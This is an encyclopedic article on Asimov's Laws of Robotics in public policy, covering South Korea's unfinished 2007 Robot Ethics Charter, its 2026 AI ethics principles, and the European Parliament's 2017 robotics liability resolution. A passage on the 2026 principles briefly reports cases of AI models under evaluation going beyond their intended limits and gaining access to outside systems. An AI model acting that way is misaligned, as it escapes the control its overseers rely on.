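# Asimov's Laws of Robotics in public policy: South Korea's robot ethics charter and the European Parliament's 2017 resolution

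## Asimov's Laws and what it means for a government to invoke them

Asimov's Laws of Robotics are rules of conduct for robots that the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented in the early 1940s for his short stories. The original three forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of importance. Asimov later added a fourth. He published the Laws about sixteen years before the engineer Joseph Engelberger built the first industrial robot, in 1958. South Korea's government invoked the Laws in connection with a Robot Ethics Charter that it announced in 2007. In 2010, a British group considered and rejected the Laws, then wrote its own principles. The European Parliament wrote the Laws into a 2017 resolution asking for new European Union law on robots.

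### The Laws and their ranking

Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940, at the age of twenty, because he was tired of a stock plot in which the robot turns on its maker. Clarke's two-part article for computing professionals, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), quotes him: "My robots were machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers." The Laws were to be the safety features that engineers built into these machines. Asimov worked them out in conversation with John W. Campbell, editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Each man later gave the other most of the credit, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac*.

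The Laws reached print piecemeal. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* traces the First Law, on its own, to the story "Liar!" of May 1941. All three appeared together in March 1942, in Asimov's *Runaround* (1942). (The European Parliament's footnote on the Laws dates that story to 1943.)

Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being or, through inaction ...". The Second Law requires a robot to "obey the orders given it by human beings" unless an order would conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires a robot to "protect its own existence" as long as doing so does not conflict with the first two laws.

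The exceptions written into the laws rank them. If a man orders a robot to kill his neighbor, the robot refuses, because the First Law overrides the Second. If he orders it to take itself apart, it apparently must comply, because the Second overrides the Third. Clarke notes that the ranking also prevents a robot under attack from defending itself if the defense would injure the attacker.

Asimov added the fourth law in two stages. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that run the world's economy interpret the First Law as protecting humanity as a whole. In the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, a robot states as a separate law that a robot "may not injure humanity" or stand by while humanity comes to harm. Asimov called it the Zeroth Law because lower-numbered laws take precedence, and he added an exception to the First Law that lets a robot harm a person if the good of humanity requires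 it. A human character objects that one can point to an injured person but not to an injured humanity. The first robot to act on the Zeroth Law cannot be sure it has chosen rightly, and the doubt destroys its brain. Clarke thought the addition also made Asimov's robots more inclined to manage people for their own good.

### "Runaround"

The story takes place on Mercury, where two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have come to see whether a mining station can reopen. The photo-cell banks that shield them from the sun are failing, and they need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends their one modern robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not returned. Its radio signal shows that it has circled the pool four times in two hours.

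Powell works out the cause. Donovan had casually told Speedy where the selenium was and to go and get it, without hinting that two lives depended on it. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in this model, which is as expensive as a battleship. The pool also poses a danger that nobody knew about. Volcanic gas there contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron in Mercury's heat, and a robot is mostly iron.

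Powell explains that each Law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, a drive of a certain strength, and the stronger drive wins. An order normally produces a stronger drive than self-protection does. Here the order was weak and the instinct for self-protection was unusually strong, and that instinct grows as the robot nears the gas. Asimov gives no equation, but we can write one. Let O be the strength of the drive to obey the order, and let D(r) be the strength of the drive to avoid danger at a distance r from the pool. D(r) rises as r shrinks. Speedy advances when it is far from the pool, where O is greater than D(r), and retreats when it is close, where D(r) is greater than O. It ends up at the distance where D(r) = O and runs in a circle around the pool, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan as if drunk because the balanced drives have put half of its brain out of order.

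This departs slightly from the Laws as written, which rank any order, however casual, above self-preservation. Speedy should have walked into the gas. Asimov gets his plot by treating the ranking as a matter of usual strengths, so that a strong drive for self-preservation can counteract a weak order. The later novels go further. In them, Clarke observes, the force of each Law varies with the robot's programming, circumstances, earlier instructions and experience. Even in the fiction, then, the Laws that people quote differ from the mechanism inside the robots.

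The engineers first have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy. The hot acid gives off carbon monoxide, which raises D in the equation, so Speedy backs away from the pool, toward the men. When the gas disperses, Speedy returns to its circle. "We can only change the position of balance," Powell says. They need a drive that outweighs both of the others, so Powell walks into the sunlight, past the point from which he could get back alone, and calls for help. One of the older robots follows him, although he shouts at it to stay away and its makers built it not to move without a human rider. Speedy recovers and carries him into the shade. The men then send Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it is back in forty-two minutes.

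Nobody in the story is obviously careless. A company protected a costly product and an engineer gave a routine order in a routine tone, and together these actions nearly killed two people. The First Law didn't help until Speedy could see a person in danger.

Asimov built many of his robot stories like this, around a Law that fails or takes effect unexpectedly. In "Liar!" a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear, because it senses that the truth would hurt them and counts hurt feelings as harm. In another story a robot is told to pull a bar "firmly" and, being far stronger than the man who gave the order, bends the bar and wrecks the controls of an experiment. Asimov wrote, in a passage that Clarke quotes, that there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" to keep supplying him with plots. Clarke accordingly treats the Laws as a literary device first, and the stories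 as thought experiments on a design. The stories do not show that the design is worthless, since the First Law saves Powell's life. But a government that takes the Laws from them as a model of safe engineering is adopting a design in which Asimov himself found faults for some forty years.

### Who has to obey

Every rule places a duty on someone or something, which lawyers call the rule's addressee. The addressee need not be the rule's grammatical subject. If a safety code reads "a lift must not move while its doors are open", the duty falls on whoever makes or maintains the lift, since a lift cannot read the code. Asimov's Laws are worded in much the same way, with "a robot" as the subject of each, but in the fiction the robot is also the addressee. The character Powell describes the Laws as the rules "built most deeply into a robot's positronic brain" (Asimov's imaginary hardware). The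 robot's circuits physically prevent it from breaking the Laws, rather than leaving it to read them and decide to comply.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the constraints that Asimov's Laws impose "matters of jurisprudence rather than scientific principle", and their wording is legal, with its "may not" and "must" and its exceptions. They are an odd kind of law, though, because Asimov's typical robot cannot choose to break them, whereas a person can choose to break a statute and take the consequences.

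Asimov's Laws place no obligations on the people in his stories. In "Little Lost Robot", standard robots keep "rescuing" staff from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation, so officials obtain robots that lack the second half of the First Law, which forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight toward a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, and then let it fall. Yet the officials break none of the Laws by ordering these machines. Ordinary politics and law are what restrain people in Asimov's world. The older robots in "Runaround" will not move without a rider because they date from a time when Earth seemed likely to ban robots and the manufacturers were trying to reassure the public. Donovan remarks that it did not help them. Asimov later compared the Laws with the safety features of ordinary tools, which gives the designer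 a larger role, but in the stories the Laws are instructions to the robots.

### What a policy text can do with the Laws

A government that turns Asimov's Laws into policy has to decide whether to keep them as rules for robots. If it does, in practice it would have to order manufacturers to build them in. The manufacturers would then have a duty too, but the rules would still list what a machine must and must not do. They would work only if engineers could build a machine that can tell a human being from a robot, an order from a casual request, and harm from mere discomfort. Someone would also have to check the machine, since a government can't simply declare that the Laws are in its brain, as a novelist can. Clarke points out that in real life someone must be able to prevent, detect and deal with bad programming and tampering.

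A government can also recast the Laws as duties on people. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) does this, applying the Laws to those who design, produce and operate robots, on the ground that the Laws cannot be converted into machine code. Robots then don't need to understand the word "harm", but much legal work remains, because "a robot may not injure a human being" does not specify what a manufacturer owes. It might owe reasonable care in design, or compensation for every injury, however careful it had been.

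A government can also cite the Laws in order to reject them, as the British group did before it set out five principles for the designers, builders and users of robots. These fictional rules probably come up because everyone in the field already has them in mind. Engelberger traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager, and Clarke thought that the Laws influenced working roboticists "if only subconsciously". A headline saying that a government has turned to Asimov's Laws could refer to any of these uses.

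### Statutes, soft law, recitals and resolutions

When a government invokes Asimov's Laws, how much it matters to an engineer or an injured person depends on the kind of document that does so. A statute is a law that a legislature passes and courts enforce with penalties or damages. The European Union legislates mainly through regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and directives, which each state must first write into its own law.

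Soft law is the name for codes, charters and guidelines that state expectations but that no court enforces as such. *Soft law 2.0*, a study by researchers at Arizona State University, counted 634 such programs on artificial intelligence published by the end of 2019, about a third of them started by governments. Only 20 dated from 2001 to 2014, so a government that announced a robot charter in 2007 was early. Soft law is quick to write and easy to amend, but nobody has to follow it. The study argues that it works only where there is some incentive to comply, such as access to insurance or research grants, or the wish to head off stricter law.

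Soft law can also become binding. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system in a non-binding recommendation, and that definition is now used in a statute, the EU's AI Act (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, in places including the EU and South Korea, and found that only 22 percent were in binding law.

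The sentence on Asimov's Laws in the European Parliament's 2017 resolution is a recital, a clause that comes before the operative part of a legal or political text and gives the reasons for it. Recitals usually begin with "whereas" and impose no obligations. The *Joint Practical Guide*, EUR-Lex's manual for people who draft EU legislation, tells drafters to use non-mandatory language in recitals and to keep out "normative provisions or political exhortations". A parliamentary resolution is not legislation, but the European Parliament lays its resolutions out in a similar way, with recitals followed by numbered paragraphs.

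The resolution is also a request, because the right to propose EU legislation belongs almost entirely to the European Commission, the Union's executive. Under the treaty article reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Article 225* (2016), the Parliament may, by a majority of all its members, ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission must give its reasons if it declines. The Commission "is not obliged to act", as the Parliament's press service acknowledges in the press release *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*. The Parliament has complained that most of the requests it made from 2011 onward had brought no suitable proposal by 2019. If the Commission does propose a law, the Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, must then agree on a text. The Parliament wanted a directive for robots, which each country would have to turn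 into national law before an injured person could rely on it in an ordinary claim against a manufacturer.

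## South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter from 2007 to the present

In early March 2007, South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that it would complete a Robot Ethics Charter within the year. Robotics was one of the country's ten "growth engines", according to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007), and the government expected robots to spread well beyond factories. BBC News' *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007) reported official forecasts that robots would routinely carry out surgery by 2018 and that every household would have a robot sometime between 2015 and 2020.

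### The drafters and their plans

In March, BBC News described the drafters as a five-member team that included futurists and a science-fiction writer. By May the team had grown to 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists, according to Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007). An August news story, *Scientists draw code of ethics for robotics* (2007), also listed robot developers and named Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University, as the team's head. Neither later account mentions the science-fiction writer.

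The publication date also changed. Reuters reported in May that the charter would appear online in early June and that the government planned to print it in elementary school textbooks. In August Kim's team was still writing it, and publication was again promised for the end of the year.

The ministry's first list of contents covered the development of robotics, its ethical limits, the ethics of users, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. According to press reports, the charter would also keep humans in control of robots, prevent illegal use, protect the data that robots collect, and make each machine identifiable and traceable.

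Kim excluded military robots from the charter, saying they would need separate rules because legal liability might cause problems. This was a large exception in South Korea, which had unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun the year before to support troops on the border.

### What officials said about Asimov

According to a BBC News paraphrase, Park Hye-Young of the ministry's robot team told the news agency AFP that the guidelines could reflect Asimov's Laws. This cautious remark seems to be the only one by a named official that connects the charter with Asimov.

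Reporters went further. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* called the charter "likely to be modeled" on Asimov's rules, and Reuters wrote that it "will likely follow" them, but neither attributed the prediction to anyone. *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007), a notice in the trade journal *Industrial Robot*, reported that the government had already drawn up the rules and that they were "not for its citizens but for the robot population". The ministry's list of contents in March, however, had included the ethics of users.

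South Korean officials themselves spoke of rules for robots. The Canadian law professor Ian Kerr's newspaper column *Minding The Machines* (2007) quoted the ministry's announcement, which described a guideline for producers and users "as well as the robots themselves". Shim Hak-bong, who ran the ministry's robot team, told Reuters that the government was writing a code "for robots and robot users and manufacturers". National Geographic News' *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007) reported that the charter would include ethical standards for people to program into robots, which would make manufacturers responsible for installing them. It is unclear from the officials' words whether they meant this or something closer to Asimov's fiction, in which the robot itself has to obey.

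### The draft's seven chapters

The ministry did produce a draft. Joo Il-yeob, a professor of police and security studies, summarized it in a 2011 Korean journal article, *Development Plan of Safety Management on Intelligent Robot*. The draft has seven chapters, most of them addressed to a different group.

| Chapter | Addressee | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | No one | Sets out human-centered ethics so that humans and robots can live and prosper together |
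| 2. Common principles | Humans and robots | Both must respect the dignity of life and the ethics of information and engineering |
| 3. Human ethics | People in general | They must always make good decisions when they build and use robots |
| 4. Robot ethics | Robots | As friends, helpers and partners that obey human orders, they must not hurt humans |
| 5. Manufacturer ethics | Manufacturers | They must build robots that protect human dignity, and have duties on recycling and data protection |
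| 6. User ethics | Users | They must respect robots as friends of humans and must not illegally modify or abuse them |
| 7. Promise of implementation | National and local government | They must take effective measures to carry out the spirit of the charter |

Hwang and Park (2020), in *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, list the same seven-chapter draft and attribute it to the ministry, so two scholarly sources give the same outline. The exact wording is less certain because the copy they cite is on a discussion board of the Korean web portal Naver, not on a government site. Any full text online is therefore best treated as unofficial.

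They also date the draft to March 2007. If that is right, the ministry had a text at about the time of its announcement, and Kim's larger team spent the following months revising it. Park's remark about Asimov may then have described this draft, because Chapter 4 closely resembles Asimov's first two Laws. Under that chapter, robots are expected to obey people and forbidden to hurt them.

The rest of Asimov's scheme is missing, at least from Joo's summary. No clause forbids a robot to stand by while someone comes to harm. The chapter also does not say what a robot should do if its owner orders it to injure someone else, but it bans injury outright and only describes robots as obedient, which suggests that the ban takes priority. As in Asimov's first two laws, the provisions on injury and obedience apply to the robot. His Third Law also requires a robot to protect itself, but Chapter 6 of the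 draft makes users responsible for protecting robots and forbids users to abuse them.

This mattered for the ministry's main promise, that humans would stay in control. Hwang and Park sorted the provisions of seven Korean ethics codes into 14 topics. In the draft robot charter, they found human control of the technology only in Chapter 4, which is addressed to robots, and nothing on preparing for malfunctions. Chapter 5 tells manufacturers that robots should respect human dignity but does not mention the need for an off switch.

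South Korea's engineers already had more specific rules to work from. By early 2008, Joo reports, the commerce ministry had developed seven national safety standards for service robots, meaning robots that work outside manufacturing. They covered such things as electrical safety, sharp edges, and the ability to survive a fall. Joo also cites a 2010 document in which the government's standards agency matched Asimov's Laws with ordinary design requirements:

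- The First Law became collision avoidance, safe speeds, shapes that cannot cut or trap anyone, and protection from electric shock.
- The Second Law became an emergency stop that takes priority, and controls that are easy to use.
- The Third Law became mechanical strength and security against unauthorized users.

A manufacturer can build all of these and an inspector can test them, but they are much narrower than the Laws. A robot could pass every test and still give a patient the wrong medicine. Joo similarly criticizes the national standards, which deal with mechanical and electrical hazards but do little about a robot that malfunctions or sets out to do harm.

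### Objections in 2007

Cheon Joon-suck, a student at Sogang University in Seoul, told Reuters that ethics rules would restrict development, and would slow the technology down if they came before anyone had built advanced robots. Kim Jae-jin, a fellow student, disagreed. He argued that people had learned from films to expect a future ruined by technology, and that a code of ethics could reassure them.

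In August, Kim Dae-won responded to the worry about restrictions by saying that the purpose was to find ways for humans and robots to coexist, "not to restrict the development of robotics". The ministry did not want to hold the industry back either. Shim said the charter showed South Korea's determination to gain "the upper hand" in service robots.

The manufacturers' complaint was nearly the opposite of Cheon's. Min Young-Gi, a manager at their trade association, did not oppose a charter but said that the industry needed "practical guidelines, not a broad, non-binding declaration". The association had just agreed to supply 8,000 robots to a chain of nursery schools, to play with children, teach them and provide extra security. A company supplying such robots needs to know what it may record and who pays if a child gets hurt. On the evidence of the draft, Min had the stronger argument, because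 a duty to make good decisions seems too vague to either slow companies down or help them.

Kerr thought that South Korea should have asked whether robots ought to be nannies and companions at all before writing rules for them. He saw two motives behind the charter. The government wanted to create a world market for domestic robots, and it expected a shortage of workers because South Korea had the lowest birth rate in the world. Robots that did housework and looked after the young and old would help with both. Kerr doubted that they were the right response to a low birth rate, or that a low birth rate was a problem, and he pointed to a *Korea Times* headline that proposed gender equality instead.

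Kerr was struck by one reason officials gave for the charter. "Imagine if some people treat androids as if the machines were their wives," Park had said. Kerr replied that it made little sense to invent "no-flirt" rules for robots before deciding whether they belonged in the home.

The draft charter proves Kerr right on his main point. Chapter 4 describes robots as friends, helpers and partners, and Chapter 6 calls for users to respect them as friends, so the text treats as settled the roles he wanted people to debate. The gap remained in 2020, when Hwang and Park found that none of the seven Korean codes dealt properly with AI taking over human jobs. Kerr's account of the government's motives was partly guesswork, though Shim's later remark about the upper hand supported the commercial half. An ethics charter may also be a poor place to settle a country's population policy.

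Kerr also asked how the government's sentry guns could follow Asimov's Laws and still serve their purpose. Kim's decision to exclude military robots left this question unanswered.

### The 2008 Act and its decree

In March 2008, a year after the announcement, South Korea gave the charter a legal basis in the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act*. The Act is mainly meant to promote the robot industry. It defines an intelligent robot as a mechanical device that perceives its surroundings for itself, discerns circumstances and moves voluntarily.

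Article 2 defines the charter as a code of conduct for "persons involved in the development, manufacture, and use of intelligent robots", meant to prevent harm, such as the "destruction of social order", that robots' growing abilities might cause. This definition leaves out the robots themselves, which the ministry's announcement a year earlier had included, so a chapter like the draft's Chapter 4 would not fit it. The change brought South Korea into line with "roboethics", a term that researchers had formally introduced at a symposium in Italy in 2004. Joo explains that roboethics is an ethics for the people who design, produce and use robots, not for machines.

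Under Article 18, the government "may enact and promulgate" such a charter, but it is not required to, and no deadline applies. The Act does require the government to take steps to publicize the charter. Under Article 5, the government must also draw up a plan for the robot industry every five years that covers, among other things, how to put the charter into practice.

A presidential decree sets out the detailed rules for the charter. In the version in force at the end of 2010, which Joo describes, Article 16 required the charter to cover the ethical direction of robot technology and values and guidelines for people who develop, make and use robots. The minister had to consult other ministries and robotics organizations, then publish the charter without delay. The provision on the charter's content has since moved to Article 11 of the decree (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024),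 and Article 7 covers the composition of a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee.

Even a finished charter would have been soft law, with little compulsory force. Joo considered this a serious weakness because the charter was the only part of the robot legislation that dealt substantively with safety.

### Why no charter followed

In 2008 the Ministry of Knowledge Economy, which had taken over the commerce ministry's role, held a workshop in Seoul, the country's first on the ethics of intelligent robots. The participants agreed that the subject deserved research and that the government should balance technology against ethics. They agreed on little else, and Joo lists open questions such as whether a robot is simply a machine or a new species, how a charter would relate to other human norms, and whether a robot can have morals. The participants also wanted to hear from people of different religions,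 cultures and social classes.

They concluded that expert study and public agreement had to come first. The government, which had promised a text within ten months, postponed the charter to the medium or long term without setting a date. Some of these questions arise from trying to write duties for robots. A code for manufacturers and users only, as Article 2 envisages, would not have required deciding whether a robot is a new species.

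Three years later the charter was still under discussion, and Joo urged the government to finish it quickly so that South Korea could lead the drafting of an international charter. Joo also found the draft too human-centered. Joo argued that future robots might equal or surpass people, so the charter should at least consider giving them rights to life and property and making them liable to punishment. Those provisions would have taken the charter further from the Act's definition.

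At a 2019 conference on robot ethics in London, Young Lim Choi and four colleagues presented a paper on the making of the charter. In its subtitle, they call their version a "revised proposition in 2018". Hwang and Park still listed the ministry's text as a draft in their 2020 survey of Korean ethics codes. The government appears never to have officially issued a charter.

The government still has the power to enact the charter. The legislature amended the Act in October 2025, and the table of contents from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) still includes Article 18, which covers the charter's enactment. Over the years, the legislature has removed other provisions, including Articles 10 to 16 and the entire chapter on robot investment companies. It has also added more practical articles on safety certification for robots that move around outdoors, mandatory insurance, and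 a scheme for covering liability for damage.

### The AI law and ethics principles of 2026

South Korea's main statute on artificial intelligence, the AI Basic Act, came into force in January 2026. Ministers adopted national AI ethics principles on August 21, 2026, with Article 27 of the act as their legal basis. The government had earlier failed to complete a similar document for robots.

The science ministry published a first draft of the revised AI ethics principles in May and received 116 written comments, according to Choi Hyo-kyung's 2026 report for the news site iNews24. The second draft made responsibility a separate principle, which the first had not done. The ministry held a public debate on the second draft a week before ministers adopted the final text. At the debate, Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said the country already had binding rules in the AI Basic Act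 but also needed minimum standards that everyone could accept. He added that the standards should change with the times.

The final text runs to 23 pages. It sets out three values (human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles: human-centeredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, responsibility, safety, reliability and transparency. The developers' forum PyTorchKR, in its guide to the government's AI ethics principles (2026), points out a footnote about a newer kind of risk, seen in cases developers have disclosed where AI models under evaluation went beyond their intended limits and gained access to outside systems.

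The principles assign roles to three groups: suppliers of AI, its users, and government and society. *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (Lee, 2026) similarly lists developers, providers, users, government agencies and civil society. Neither list includes machines, and the principles have no counterpart to Chapter 4 of the 2007 draft. The footnote concerns systems that act in ways their makers did not intend, but the duty to address such behavior still falls on people.

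PyTorchKR traces the principles to a set of AI ethics standards that the government issued in 2020, and mentions neither Asimov nor the robot charter in that history. Either may appear in passing somewhere in the 23 pages of the 2026 text, but that text does not build on the 2007 charter.

The principles are not binding either and do not replace any law, although ethical standards for particular fields are supposed to build on them. Experts quoted in Lee's *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) called them closer to a broad declaration of values than to enforceable rules, much as Min had said of the robot charter nineteen years earlier. This time the government has promised guidance based on real cases and self-assessment checklists for companies in each sector.

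## The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics

South Korea's charter stayed a draft, but the European Parliament adopted its resolution on February 16, 2017. Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive on robots and civil liability, the part of the law that decides who compensates an injured person. In the recitals, it listed the US, Japan, China and South Korea among the countries considering or already taking regulatory action on robots. It worried that if Europe didn't act, it might have to follow standards set by other countries.

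### From working group to vote

In January 2015 the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided to set up a working group on the legal questions that robots and AI raise. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Socialist, became rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through the Parliament. She had been a teacher until 1989 and later a government minister. She told Weng, in *A European perspective on robot law*, that she was not a scientist but that new technologies fascinated her. Her *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016), dated May 31, turned the group's work into a complete motion for a resolution.

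Six other committees sent opinions, and Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, lists 926 amendments. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) gives the revised text, which the Legal Affairs Committee approved on January 12 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

The full Parliament then cut passages on jobs that had raised the possibility of a tax on robots' work and a general basic income. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* described Delvaux as bitter about the changes. In a statement carried by EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), she accused a right-wing coalition of ignoring possible harm to the job market. Parliament left the sentence on Asimov's Laws unchanged.

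Sources give different counts for the final vote. The European Parliament's (2017) press release gives 396 in favor, 123 against and 85 abstentions, as do Agence Europe and EU Reporter. The Parliament's online summary of the procedure gives 451, 138 and 20. The first count is probably right, since the press service published it on the afternoon of the vote. The second may belong to one of the separate votes on individual passages. Both exceed the 376 votes, out of 751 members, needed to make a formal request to the Commission.

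### A care robot and the 1985 directive

The main argument for a new law was that existing rules would not adequately protect people hurt by robots that learn. In a hypothetical case, a care home buys a robot that lifts patients out of bed and adjusts its grip and speed from experience. After eight months the robot has learned to lift faster, and it breaks a patient's arm, even though no part has failed, the staff have followed the manual, and nobody has given a wrong order.

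Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, the manufacturer pays if the patient proves her injury, a defect in the robot, and a causal link between the two. Lawyers call this strict liability because she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

Proving the defect is the hard part. The patient must show that a machine working as designed was less safe than people have a right to expect, and she will probably need an expert to examine its software. The manufacturer can reply that the defect did not exist when it put the robot on the market, or that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed it. If either defense succeeds, she can still sue the care home under national law, but she would usually have to show negligence, and the staff did nothing wrong, so she may get nothing.

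The Parliament described the gap as wider than this. According to one recital, the 1985 directive can cover only damage from a robot's "manufacturing defects". That reading is too narrow, because the directive's test is the safety that people have a right to expect, and a product can also fail that test because of bad design or poor instructions. The patient has a claim against the manufacturer but may be unable to prove it.

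### How the sentence on Asimov's Laws changed

In recital L of the draft report, Delvaux wrote that Asimov's Laws must be regarded as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware". Her reason was that nobody can convert the Laws into machine code. Her wording left open the possibility that the Laws would one day apply to the robots themselves, as they do in the fiction.

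The European Parliament's list of committee amendments from October 2016 includes two proposals to change this recital. Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member, wanted to delete it. Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni, both of the center-right European People's Party, wanted to remove only the clause on self-awareness and add a sentence to make the processes that give robots and AI built-in autonomy and the ability to learn subject to Asimov's Laws too.

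The Legal Affairs Committee accepted the cut and shortened the new sentence to a phrase. In the text it approved in January, the Laws still apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, and the added phrase makes clear that this includes robots with "built-in autonomy and self-learning". The passage was recital U in the committee's version and became recital T when the plenary deleted an earlier recital on jobs and a robot tax.

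Boni had also worked on the same idea as rapporteur for the civil liberties committee, whose opinion Delvaux attached to the January report. The committee wanted autonomous robots to be subject to "robust conceptual laws or principles", for example that a robot may not kill or harm human beings and must obey them. These are close to Asimov's first two Laws, and they again describe what the robot must do. In the debate on the eve of the vote, however, Boni favoured soft law over a strict statute, saying that it was not the time for strong regulation (European Parliament, 2017).

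The change of wording makes little practical difference for the care robot. The robot is not self-aware, so Delvaux's version already addressed the laws to its makers. But the adopted sentence has no time limit, and it rules out the argument that makers are no longer responsible for a robot that teaches itself. The French lawyer Nathalie Nevejans and the researcher Anders Sandberg objected to the sentence itself.

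In the footnote on the Laws, Delvaux's draft cited Asimov's story as "Runabout", from 1943. The committee corrected the title to "Runaround" but kept the wrong year. The footnote lists the Zeroth Law last and omits the accompanying exception to the First Law.

### The Charter on Robotics

The Parliament put its instructions for designers in a Charter on Robotics, annexed to the resolution, rather than in Recital T. It asked the Commission to take the Charter's principles into account when proposing laws. The Charter consists of a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licenses for designers and users.

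The engineers' code is voluntary. Its principle that "robots should not harm a human" is nearly Asimov's First Law, but it is a commitment for researchers rather than robots. According to the preamble, such a code should treat "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". Under the code, engineers should also take precautions in proportion to the risk, disclose dangers promptly, and program robots so that users can undo unwanted actions.

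The license for designers is more concrete. Designers should:

- build in obvious kill switches, as far as reasonable design objectives allow;
- make it possible to reconstruct and trace the steps in a robot's decisions;
- ensure that people can identify a robot as a robot when they deal with it;
- get a favorable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment.

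If a care robot sped up while lifting a patient and injured her, a nurse could stop it with a kill switch. A traceable record could show when and why the robot sped up, which the patient would need as evidence for her claim. Paragraph 12 of the resolution recommends a similar safeguard, a "black box" that records an advanced robot's operations and the logic behind its decisions. South Korea's draft charter contained no instruction for manufacturers to fit an off switch.

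The Charter includes "licenses" but names no body to issue or withdraw them and sets no penalty for ignoring them. The license for users, for example, forbids them to turn a robot into a weapon but provides no means of enforcing the ban.

### Who pays under the draft and the resolution

Delvaux's draft asked for strict liability as a rule, in a form that would have helped the patient more than the 1985 directive does. The patient would have had to prove only that she was injured and that the robot's harmful behavior caused the injury, whether or not the robot had a defect.

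The next paragraph of the draft worked against this by making liability proportionate. The greater a robot's autonomy or ability to learn, the less responsibility "other parties" would bear, though a long "education" would increase the responsibility of the robot's "teacher". The draft gave no formula, but suppose a court values the patient's injury at €100,000 and attributes 40 percent of it to what the robot taught itself. The people involved would then owe her €60,000. The draft also ruled out reducing compensation solely because a machine caused the injury, so the other €40,000 would have to come from insurance, a fund, or the robot itself.

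The Parliament reversed this rule in paragraph 56 of the resolution. Under that paragraph, the trainer's responsibility increases with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training, and "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". The phrase "at least at the present stage" sets a time limit similar to the one the drafters had removed from the sentence on Asimov's Laws.

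Paragraph 56 does not define "trainer". The care robot learned by lifting the home's patients, so the trainer could be the home, although its staff never meant to teach the robot anything. The trainer could equally be the manufacturer, which wrote the learning software. The Parliament also warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills that a robot learns by itself, but it did not specify who is responsible for the second kind.

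The resolution otherwise offered the patient less than the draft had. The Parliament no longer asked for strict liability as the rule, and instead left the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which holds liable the person who is able to minimize the risk. That might be the manufacturer, which could have capped the lifting speed, or the home, which could have supervised the lifts. The plenary also dropped a committee proposal to study collective claims by consumers against manufacturers.

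Paragraph 59 asks the Commission to study several ways of securing the money:

| Option | What it could mean for the patient |
|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer of the robot's producer or owner pays, as after a car accident |
| Compensation fund | The fund pays if no insurance covers the damage |
| Limited liability | Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contribute to a fund, or jointly take out insurance, limit what they themselves owe |
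| Registration number | She can look up the robot's fund and its contributors in an EU register |
| Electronic person | The robot itself owes her the money |

### The electronic person

The last option would give at least the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property and owe debts. The attraction is that the patient could claim against the robot itself even if no human could have foreseen the accident.

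Because a robot can pay compensation only if it has money, Delvaux's draft suggested a fund that could receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. The committee removed this idea but kept part of the sentence, so paragraph 59(b) of the resolution contains the phrase "not only" before the fund's role of guaranteeing compensation, without a matching "but also".

The committee also softened the proposed status. The draft gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", but the resolution mentions only their responsibility for damage. It places the idea "in the long run" and adds "possibly" to the draft's proposal to apply the status to robots that make autonomous decisions. Genethique's *European Parliament*, an article on a bioethics news site, traces the new time frame to a compromise amendment of January 12, 2017. Even in the draft, Delvaux had asked the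 Commission only to explore the status alongside the other options.

Opponents still attacked the idea of legal personality for robots. In a study for the European Parliament, Nevejans urged members to resist calls for a legal personality "based on science fiction". The campaign group Europe for Family, quoted by Genethique, found it unacceptable to put robots on the same level as human beings. In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, warned of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the cost of their mistakes. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics wrote to the Commission that supporters of the idea overestimated what robots could do.

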